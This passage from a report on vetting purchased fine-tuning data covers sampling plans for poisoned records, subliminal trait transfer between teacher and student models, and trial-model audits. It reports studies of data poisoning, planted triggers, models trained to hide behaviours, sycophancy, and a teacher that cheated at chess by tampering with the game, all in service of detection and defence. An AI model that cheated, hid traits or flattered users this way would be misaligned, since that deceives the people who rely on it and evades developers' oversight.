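A dataset with fewer than 250 poisoned records is not necessarily safe. The figure comes from training on whole documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, more than three times the length assumed for a record in the running purchase. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning records were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. On the other hand, they studied only a few simple behaviours, and did not test whether a behaviour planted at the start survives developers' usual further training. In one of their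 experiments, more training on clean text weakened the planted behaviour. They also note that nobody has closely studied how practical it is to infiltrate a firm's contractors. For planning an inspection, 250 is a reasonable starting number, and ten is a useful pessimistic case.

An attacker needs about the same number of poisoned records however large the dataset is, so larger deliveries take more work to inspect. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned records, the buyer must read a random sample of about 600 records from a delivery of 50,000, but about 6,000 from a delivery of 500,000.

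The standard plan is close to useless here. If the 250 are spread evenly over five batches, each batch has a defect rate of 0.5% and passes 99.9% of the time. A sample of 200 would contain one of them on average. Even if the reader recognised it, it would be only one of the five permitted defects, and the batch would still pass.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a critical defect as one that is likely to endanger people or to make a major item, such as a ship, fail at its task. It lets the buyer have every unit inspected for critical defects and reject the batch as soon as one is found. A data buyer should treat a confirmed poisoned record the same way.

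### Reviewers who miss things

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every bad record they read. If they recognise only a share r of them, the number of records they need to read rises to roughly 3 ÷ (p × r). For example, if they recognise only one poisoned record in twenty because the rest read like ordinary answers, they need to read about 11,900 records instead of 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 250. If they can't recognise any, as with hidden traits, they will find none even if they read all 50,000.

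Nobody knows the true value of r for poisoned records, which depends on how much effort the attacker put in. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess.

For ordinary errors a buyer can measure r, and it should also measure how often reviewers object to good records. Statisticians call the share of bad records that an inspector catches the sensitivity, and the share of good records that an inspector passes the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. It is the formula that estimates the share of machine-written text from a detector's flags, in terms that suit any inspector:

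true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 8% of the second batch, or 800 records. The corrected rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.77, or about 6.5%, so the grader correctly flagged about 520 records, wrongly flagged 280 and missed 130.

The correction is only as good as the two rates that go into it. Lee and colleagues also give a margin of error. In a simplified form that is accurate enough for large samples, the 95% margin is

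1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s) ÷ g + t² × r(1 − r) ÷ b ] ÷ (r + s − 1).

Here p is now the observed rate, n the number of records inspected, t the corrected rate, s the specificity measured on g good records, and r the sensitivity measured on b bad ones. If people checked the grader on 200 good records and 100 bad ones, the estimate of 6.5% has a margin of about 3 percentage points, even though the grader read the whole batch. Checking it on 1,000 good records instead of 200 reduces the margin to about 1.6 points, while checking it on 1,000 bad ones instead of 100 hardly changes the margin. When most records are good, a small error in the false-alarm rate matters more than a large one in the sensitivity, so extra labelling is more useful on good records.

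Inspectors' errors also make the standard plan less reliable. With a specificity of 97%, inspectors will wrongly object to about six good records in every 200. Added to the real defects, these false objections reduce the chance that a batch meeting the 1% limit will pass from 98% to about 24%. A second person should therefore confirm each objection before it counts, so that honest vendors are not unfairly penalized.

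Rechecking only the records that the first reader flagged won't catch the defects that reader missed. If the first reader catches 80% of defects, a batch with 5% defects appears to have 4%, and its chance of passing rises from 7% to 19%. Increasing the sample to 250 records while keeping the limit of five defects brings that chance back to 7%.

To measure sensitivity, the developer can mix records with known faults into the reviewers' work without identifying them. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between about 66% and 90%. The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction. Planting some sound records as well measures how often a reviewer wrongly flags a record. The developer must remove the faulty records before training. This method is of little use for poison, because a reviewer who catches harmless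 stand-ins may still miss what a patient attacker would write.

### Drawing the sample

The developer should choose the sample records itself, after the vendor has signed the manifest. Otherwise the vendor could pick its best work, or improve the selected records before delivering them. If the vendor suspects the developer of hunting for bad records, the two can agree to generate the selection from a number that neither controls, such as the next day's lottery draw. Either side can then check the selection by repeating it.

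The random sample also has to stay separate from the records that the software flagged. Klie and colleagues warn that automatic error detection is a poor basis for estimating quality because it picks out the worst records. People should review the flagged records too, and the vendor should fix them, but the quality estimate should not include them.

A random sample of 200 from the freelancers' part would, on average, miss about two of the 60 freelancers. The developer can avoid this by dividing the records into groups, or strata, by freelancer and drawing at random within each one. A sample of 250 allows four records from every freelancer and a fifth from ten freelancers chosen at random. This gives a much better estimate of the batch's quality than of any one freelancer's. Four records will expose someone whose answers are all bad, and if half are bad, the four will include at least one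 bad answer 94% of the time. If a tenth are bad, they will do so only 34% of the time.

The developer should group the drafts by the topic description that the model worked from. There are 400 descriptions, each of which produced ten records, and a mistake in a description can spoil all ten. The formulas assume that defects occur independently, so the developer should choose 250 descriptions at random and read one draft from each.

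### What counts as a defect, and who decides

Most arguments over an inspection are about single records. One reviewer thinks an answer is too brief, and the vendor replies that the instructions asked for brevity. The contract should define defects by reference to the written instructions, with a few examples of each kind, and sort them into the three classes that the military standard uses. For this purchase they could be:

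| Class | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A poisoned record; a real person's private details; text copied from a source that the vendor may not use | None allowed |
| Major | A false statement; a response that ignores part of the prompt | AQL of 1% |
| Minor | A spelling mistake; wrong formatting | AQL of 4% |

When a reviewer objects to a record, a second reviewer reads it without knowing what the first one said. If they disagree, a third person decides, preferably someone both companies accept. The vendor sees the confirmed defects and has five business days to challenge them. If competent reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of answer, the instructions are probably unclear, and the developer should rewrite them and not count those answers against the vendor.

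### After a failure

Under the ISO rules, as set out in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a buyer moves to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. The buyer returns to normal inspection after five batches in a row pass, and stops accepting deliveries after five fail under tightened inspection. These rules suit a factory that ships every week. A developer buying five batches could move to tightened inspection after the second batch at the earliest, and would then have at most three left, too few to return to normal inspection or to stop accepting deliveries under the rules.

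iTeh Standards' *ISO 2859-2:2020* is a companion standard for single batches and short series. Its plans start from a limiting quality, which is a defect rate so high that the buyer wants only a low chance, generally about 10%, of accepting a batch that has it. The plan that samples 250 records and allows five defects meets that condition at a rate of 5%, if reviewers catch 80% of the defects. Instead of using the switching rules, the buyer can set a simple rule of its own that lowers the limit for the next inspection from five major defects to three after any failure. At the lower limit, a batch with 1% defects would still pass about 86% of the time, while one with 5% would pass only about 1% of the time.

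After a rejection, a vendor might correct only the six defects that the developer found and resubmit the batch. If 3% of the records are bad, almost all the bad ones would still be there, and the batch would have about an 83% chance of passing by luck within three attempts at the normal limit. The military standard allowed resubmission only after the supplier had re-examined every unit and removed or corrected the defects. Data vendors should meet the same requirement, and the developer should draw a fresh sample each time.

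### A pass rule for the running purchase

The developer and the vendor could write the following rule into the order.

1. The vendor delivers the batch with a signed manifest. If any hash is wrong, the developer returns the batch unread.
2. Software checks every record. The vendor replaces duplicates, empty or broken records, and any others that a person confirms as faulty.
3. The developer then draws 250 records from the freelancers' part and 250 from the drafts, by worker and by topic description.
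4. Each part passes if its sample contains no more than five confirmed major defects and 14 confirmed minor ones.
5. One confirmed critical defect suspends the whole batch. The vendor traces the record, and the developer examines everything else from the same worker or source before deciding.
6. If a part fails, the vendor re-examines all of it and may resubmit it once. The developer draws a new sample and accepts no more than three major defects. The same limit applies to that part of the next batch.
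7. A pass does not reduce any warranty, and it does not prevent the developer from rejecting the batch after a test training run.

The fifth point will probably matter least often but have the most serious consequences when it does. Over five batches the developer would read 2,500 records, almost certainly including at least one of 250 poisoned records. If reviewers recognise one in twenty of the poisoned records they read, the chance that they would notice any is a little under half.

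In the second batch, reviewers flag major defects in 11 of the freelancers' 250 records. Second readers confirm four, so that part passes. In the drafts, reviewers flag 15 and second readers confirm nine, so that part fails. Five of the nine give tax thresholds from an earlier year. The vendor finds that one staff member had copied old figures into 30 topic descriptions, which affects 300 drafts. It corrects those drafts, re-examines the other 3,700 and resubmits the part. The new sample contains two major defects.

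Reading the three samples, 750 records in total, takes about 38 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $1,900, compared with $100,000 for the batch. The developer has found a fault in 300 records that it would otherwise have used to train its model. It still cannot say that the drafts meet the 1% limit, because two defects in 250 records, with reviewers who catch 80% of defects, are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

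## Traits that pass through data without a visible sign

Reviewers found the outdated tax thresholds in the second batch because anyone who knows the current figures can see that the old ones are wrong. But a model can also learn things from data that reviewers cannot detect by reading it. When a developer trains one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), the student can acquire dispositions of the teacher that the text never mentions. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the example purchase, it mainly concerns the 20,000 model-drafted records.

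### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it in many ways for its favourite animal.

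Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers for other reasons, so the team trained a second student as a control, using lists from the same model without the instruction. Students whose teachers had a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

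The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In one experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The team kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, yet the student became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number lists, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with number lists, in which 29.55% of the student's answers were misaligned.

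Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filter had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples of it into a model's prompt, and read many records themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The team's April 2026 Nature paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

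### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer should be expected whenever the teacher and student start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To see why, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls equals a, and its output on number lists equals a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 0.1, so its output on number lists also rises to 0.1.

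The student also starts with both weights at 0, and the developer trains it only to match the teacher's output on number lists. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training never involved owls. If the student were built differently, so that its output on number lists depended only on weight b, the same training would leave weight a at 0.

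The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the developer trains the student to reduce the squared difference, the first step changes its weights by

d ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ,

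where η is the size of the step. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · d ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step takes the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, but never away. The subject of the prompt makes no difference. (The derivation for squared error follows Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.)

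The theorem does not fully describe real fine-tuning. It covers one very small step, while a developer takes hundreds or thousands of larger ones, usually with an optimiser that rescales the change to each weight. In the derivation, the student matches the teacher's full output, which for a language model means the probability of every possible next token. A vendor delivers only the text the teacher produced, which is a much noisier signal. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the preference came from an instruction. It gives no minimum size for the effect, so the student may move towards the teacher without any noticeable change in behaviour.

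Experiments with small networks suggest that the idea still holds over many training steps, but only weakly. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), student networks learned to match outputs unrelated to digits and were then tested on handwritten digits. About 78% of the training steps also pointed towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even so, the students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a similar test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75%, and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%.

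### What carries the trait

The theorem does not identify which part of a number list carries a preference for owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, suggests that certain tokens are linked. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens but represents them in a space with only thousands of dimensions, so it cannot keep them all separate. Making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely, such as "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to name owls. When the team merely told a model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%.

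Linked tokens explain only part of the transfer. Most of them are improbable, but preventing the teacher from choosing improbable tokens reduced the success rate only from 60% to about 28%. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer persists without training on linked tokens, and traced the signal to a few divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would have continued the text differently.

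*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) reports that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the direction without any instruction was enough to transfer the preference. This also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the animals tested, neither adding the direction nor training on the teacher's numbers changed the model's stated preference.

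These accounts are largely compatible, since one can describe where the signal sits in the text and another what the student learns from it. Liu and colleagues add that the signal builds up over many records. They scored each record by how much more likely the teacher's hidden instruction made it. The score barely predicted the effect of training on a single record, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Across groups of records and 200 training steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. A buyer is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by finding and removing a few records.

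Madl argues that the location of the signal determines which audits can work. In a small artificial network, a calculation made before training predicted very accurately how much would transfer. The same calculation was no use in language models, where a preference for a single word passed through the links between tokens, but a scan of the trained student model for unusually probable words could detect the preference. Even when the word itself was removed from the training signal, the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level.

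Madl's third case, sycophancy, is the most worrying for a buyer. This habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong passed to the student mainly through the network's inner layers. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits missed it in two model families. A clean result from an audit designed for one of these cases is therefore no evidence about the others.

### What transfers, and how easily it fails

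For a while, most of the known examples were about as simple as a preference for owls, which would do a chatbot little harm. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. In the experiment closest to this report's example purchase, they trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases and had it answer general instructions. They removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling, then trained a student model on 11,000 of the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they trained only certain layers of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

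A conditional behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and a student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and none of the others. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

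These two students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which ordinary text vendors do not supply. With text alone, the French behaviour appeared only after about 3.4 million examples. A buyer that receives data with token probabilities should treat that data as riskier.

A student usually acquires only part of a trait. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), which tested teachers compromised to different degrees, Llama students absorbed 25% to 32% of the damage, while Qwen students absorbed up to 61%. The student may also acquire a slightly different trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

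Text written by people can also carry a hidden trait if a model helped select it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes from an MIT lecture, Syla and Li (2026) explain how choosing certain pairs from an ordinary set of ranked answers can give a student model a preference that none of the pairs mentions. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores even when the student trains only on its own answers. In the running example, people accepted or rejected the freelancers' records, so this risk arises only if the vendor adds a model-based quality filter.

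Transfer is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. When the system prompt called it Qwen instead, the figure was 0.9%.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and the most transfer with medium-sized adapters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate for every adapter size. When the rate was tuned for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training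 on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, using a teacher whose internal activity the experimenters had shifted directly.

New examples strengthened transfer much more than repetition did. Students with larger adapters that trained on 10,000 lists 40 times still acquired less of the preference than students that trained on 25,800 lists twice. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights, which a developer might add for safety, also made transfer stronger. The same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless under one training method and harmful under another, and the vendor usually doesn't know which method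 the developer will use.

### Does a different base model help?

The obvious precaution is to have the vendor draft records with a model that has a different base from the one the developer will train. Early results suggested that this would nearly eliminate the risk. When Dubiński and colleagues tested it with letter counting, a Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%), although it could learn the task when taught directly.

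In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects. They trained a very large number of student models on number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal, then counted the students that were more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
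|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is far weaker. The models were small, most with 160 million parameters, and some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after so much training that the students' general language ability had declined. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

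The precaution offers much less protection against sabotage. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived every data-level screen they tested and transferred between model families. According to Feng and colleagues, later work attributes the transfer between families to faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models can often identify. If that is right, such preferences leave some visible sign, but a buyer still can't rely on screening to remove them.

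A different base model is still worth asking for, because it makes accidental transfer much less likely at little cost. The buyer has to check what the model was derived from, not just its name. Preferences transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o even though they are different products, and many downloadable models with different names are modified versions of the same base model.

### Which of the 20,000 drafts are exposed

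In the running example, the vendor has redrafted the 4,000 machine-written records in the first batch with the permissively licensed model it used for the second. Suppose that this model and the developer's chatbot are both fine-tuned versions of the same downloadable base model. The vendor has delivered 8,000 drafts and has yet to write the other 12,000. (These details are illustrative.)

In the theorem, the student learns from the difference between the two models, so a shared base model alone does not make the drafts dangerous. If the vendor had used exactly the model that the developer is about to train, with no system prompt, there would be almost nothing to transfer. Here, the differences that create the risk are the drafting model's separate fine-tuning and the vendor's system prompt. A prompt to sound enthusiastic about home improvement works in much the same way as a prompt to love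 owls.

| How the vendor drafts the records | Exposed drafts |
|---|---|
| Same base model for all five batches | All 20,000 |
| Same base model for the first two batches, another family for the last three | 8,000 strongly, 12,000 weakly |
| Another family for all five | All 20,000, but weakly |
| A model whose base nobody can establish | Treat all 20,000 as exposed |

The developer should choose the second option, because changing models is easy before the vendor has written the drafts. It should also keep the first 8,000 separate so that it can train without them if necessary. It can't assume that 8,000 is a safe number, because 10,000 number lists were enough for the smallest adapters to pick up a preference in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and nobody knows how many ordinary answers are equivalent to that many lists. The effect may well be weaker here, because people wrote 60% of the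 records in the order, while most of the students described above trained only on a teacher's output.

Some of the 30,000 freelancer records may pose the same risk. If a freelancer secretly used a chatbot, the records can carry that chatbot's traits, and the developer does not know which base model the chatbot is built on.

People edit all the drafts before delivery, but it is unclear how much this helps. The closest evidence concerns automatic changes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, but Liu and colleagues cite work in which transfer between copies of the same model survived rewriting. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer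 remained, while in OLMo models 5% to 36% remained.

An editor who corrects a date and shortens a sentence changes a draft much less than a paraphrase does. If editors change a tenth of the words, the drafting model still chose the rest. The developer can calculate the model's share by comparing the unedited drafts in the vendor's log with the delivered text. Editing is useful for removing visible mistakes, but the developer should not treat an edited draft as human writing.

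Reading more examples doesn't help if reviewers cannot recognise the trait, and removing the few that visibly show it may achieve little. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), student models could describe their teacher models' odd habits when questioned, and filtering out explicit examples of those habits did not significantly change how often the students described them.

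An honest vendor can therefore deliver a harmful dataset without breaking a promise. For example, if the drafting model tends to agree with users who are wrong, but none of the 400 topics leads it to do so, every draft will pass inspection. The vendor can truthfully warrant that it used only the named model, and the developer's chatbot may still become more sycophantic.

### Accident and sabotage

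Traits can pass through data without anyone intending it. A vendor may choose a drafting model for its low price and good writing, without knowing that its maker trained it on flawed data. It is sabotage only if someone gives the drafting model a trait on purpose or chooses a model because it has one.

The buyer needs a complete provenance record for the drafts to guard against accidental transfer of traits, and should prefer drafts from a different model family than the model being fine-tuned. A saboteur would falsify that record or use a method that works across families, so the buyer also has to control who can change the drafting model and its instructions.

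A single freelancer is unlikely to sabotage a model through a hidden trait. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of separately generated examples, while each freelancer in the second batch wrote 100 records. By comparison, 250 ordinary poisoned records were enough to plant a behaviour in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Someone at the vendor who can edit the system prompt could plant a hidden trait much more easily, because one added sentence would affect every draft.

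The evidence for both accident and sabotage comes from experiments in which researchers gave the teacher a trait or selected the data themselves. These experiments show that transfer is possible but give little indication of how often it happens in data that vendors sell. Dubiński and colleagues say they do not establish how much it matters in production, and that commercial datasets are likely to be larger and more varied than theirs, which could strengthen transfer. A lack of reported cases would be little reassurance, because a developer that noticed an odd habit in its chatbot would have little reason to suspect 20,000 harmless-looking answers about household topics.

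The developer can rerun a sample of the drafts on its own copy of the drafting model, with the logged prompts and settings. If the results match the unedited drafts, nobody at the vendor secretly used a different model or instruction for those records. But the rerun won't reveal a trait that was already in the model when its maker published it, because the developer's copy will have the same trait.

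## Training a trial model before accepting the data

The drafts in the first two batches may make the developer's chatbot more sycophantic even though each one reads well. To test this directly, the developer fine-tunes a copy of its chatbot on the drafts and questions it. This copy, called a trial model, is never used by customers. The developer compares its answers with those of a control model, which is the same chatbot fine-tuned in the same way on data the developer trusts.

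### Setting up the comparison

The trial model has to start from the exact model the developer plans to fine-tune, and its training has to match the real run, because both affect whether a hidden trait transfers. The developer should write down the settings before training, so that nobody can adjust them after an unwelcome result.

The trial needs a control model, fine-tuned on data known to be harmless, because almost any fine-tuning changes a model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports a test of a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless public set of instructions. When asked in a simple cipher for ways to destroy property, the fine-tuned model gave a list, while the original model decoded the request and refused. A developer that compared its trial model only with the original might blame the vendor for a loss of caution that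 many harmless datasets would also have caused.

The control data should resemble the delivery in subject, length and format. For the 8,000 drafts, the developer can have its own chatbot answer the same prompts without the vendor's system prompt, because a model has almost nothing hidden to learn from its own output. For the freelancers' records, the developer needs text that people wrote under supervision. If the control data has the same defect as the delivery, the comparison will not reveal it.

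The developer should train some trial models on everything delivered so far and others on the drafts alone, each with a matching control. Training on everything shows how the product would turn out. Training on the drafts alone makes a weak trait easier to see, because no human text dilutes it.

All the models then take the same tests:

- **Capability:** questions on the product's subjects, from a set the developer has never shared.
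- **Safety:** harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.
- **Preference:** favourite animals, brands, politicians and countries, and whether the model agrees with users who are wrong.
- **Open-ended:** advice, stories and long conversations, read by someone who does not know which model wrote what.

A trial model's test results can depend on the format of the questions. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, trained student models on step-by-step answers from a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal. The students seldom named the animal in response to ordinary questions, but did so more often when also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The developer should therefore run each test both in the format of the delivered data and in the format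 its customers will use.

The buyer should also repeat the safety tests with any odd phrase or instruction found during inspection. One of the models that Egler and colleagues audited had been trained on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant. It gave harmful answers to 84% of harmful requests when its prompt included the instruction from those examples, compared with 10% when the prompt had an ordinary instruction.

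### Telling a difference from noise

Two models trained on the same data will differ slightly, because the training software shuffles the records and makes other random choices. The developer should therefore train several models with different random seeds. Suppose it trains five trial models on both batches and five controls, then asks each model 400 questions in which the user states something false. The table gives illustrative figures for the percentage of answers that agree with the user.

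| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 14 | 17 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Control | 11 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |

A developer that had trained only one model of each kind could have seen a difference of anything from 0 to 9 points. With five of each, the spread within each group shows how large the noise is. The variance is 4 for the trial models and 2.5 for the controls, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

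√(4 ÷ 5 + 2.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.14 points.

The observed difference of 4 points is 3.5 times its standard error. With this few runs, noise alone would produce a difference this large about once in 100 tests, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 6.7 points.

That would be convincing from a single test, but if the developer runs 40 independent tests, the chance that at least one shows so large a difference by luck is about one in three. The developer should therefore confirm the result by repeating this test with new seeds and new questions. Suppose the difference holds up, and models trained on the drafts alone agree with false statements 22% of the time, while those trained on the freelancers' records alone stay at 12%. The drafts are then almost certainly the cause.

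Five runs of each kind would usually fail to detect a real difference of 2 points, and halving the noise takes four times as many runs. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference matters. If the confidence interval includes a difference that large, the test has not ruled out a problem with the data.

### Auditing agents

A fixed list of questions covers only the problems its writers anticipated. An auditing agent is a language model that converses with the trial model, follows up on odd answers and reports suspected problems.

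In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models so that they rarely admitted the behaviour when asked. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, though it had ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Giving it summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tries out many conversations, lowered the success rate to 30.9%, partly because the agent relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the tested model to continue as plain text outside the chat format.

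A developer's trial model may be easier to audit than the models with planted behaviours in one respect, since nobody has trained it to deny traits it picked up by accident. But the planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than a diffuse change in the trial model's manner.

The audits by Egler and colleagues come closer to a buyer's position, because their agent could read the training data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. They audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, an agent that could only query the models detected 1.4%, and one that could only read the data detected 23.1%.

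The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Hidden traits were the hardest to detect. The agent caught a model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher less often than any other harmful model. When it did catch that model, it had often mistaken the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" for an attempt to get round the model's safeguards.

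### Looking inside the trained model

A developer that has a model's weights can also compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens. They looked up which words the difference made more likely, then added an exaggerated version of it to the model and examined the text it produced. An agent given these clues and five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no clues. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the clues alone were enough to identify that preference.

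These traces fade when the training data is varied. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, agents could on average identify only the general topic, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The purchase in the running example covers hundreds of topics, so the method would probably work better on the models trained on drafts alone. Even in those models, the clearest trace may be the drafts' focus on household matters, though comparing trial and control models should remove most of that trace.

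Madl has released a free tool, distill-lint, that compares a student with its base model to find words that have become unusually probable. It uses clean students as the baseline for what counts as unusual, and the developer's control models could serve as these. The tool cannot detect sycophancy that passes through the network's inner layers, but a developer who thinks to check for it can test directly whether the model agrees with false statements.

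| Study | What the auditor could use | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% | Not measured |
| Egler and colleagues | The data, both models and all tools | 56.2% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues | The data and both models, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 0% |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences and five questions | 91%, general aim only | Not measured |

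The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different models and different definitions of success. Where the table has no false-alarm rate, the main experiment included only models in which there was something to find.

The TrojAI programme concentrated on planted triggers. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but on large models the oddities become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the planted behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but large language models accept so many possible inputs that the search becomes infeasible.

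The programme also found "natural" trojans, which models develop from accidental patterns in their training data, such as cows always standing on grass. A developer that finds a trigger in its trial model therefore can't conclude that somebody at the vendor planted it.

### Predicting the result without training

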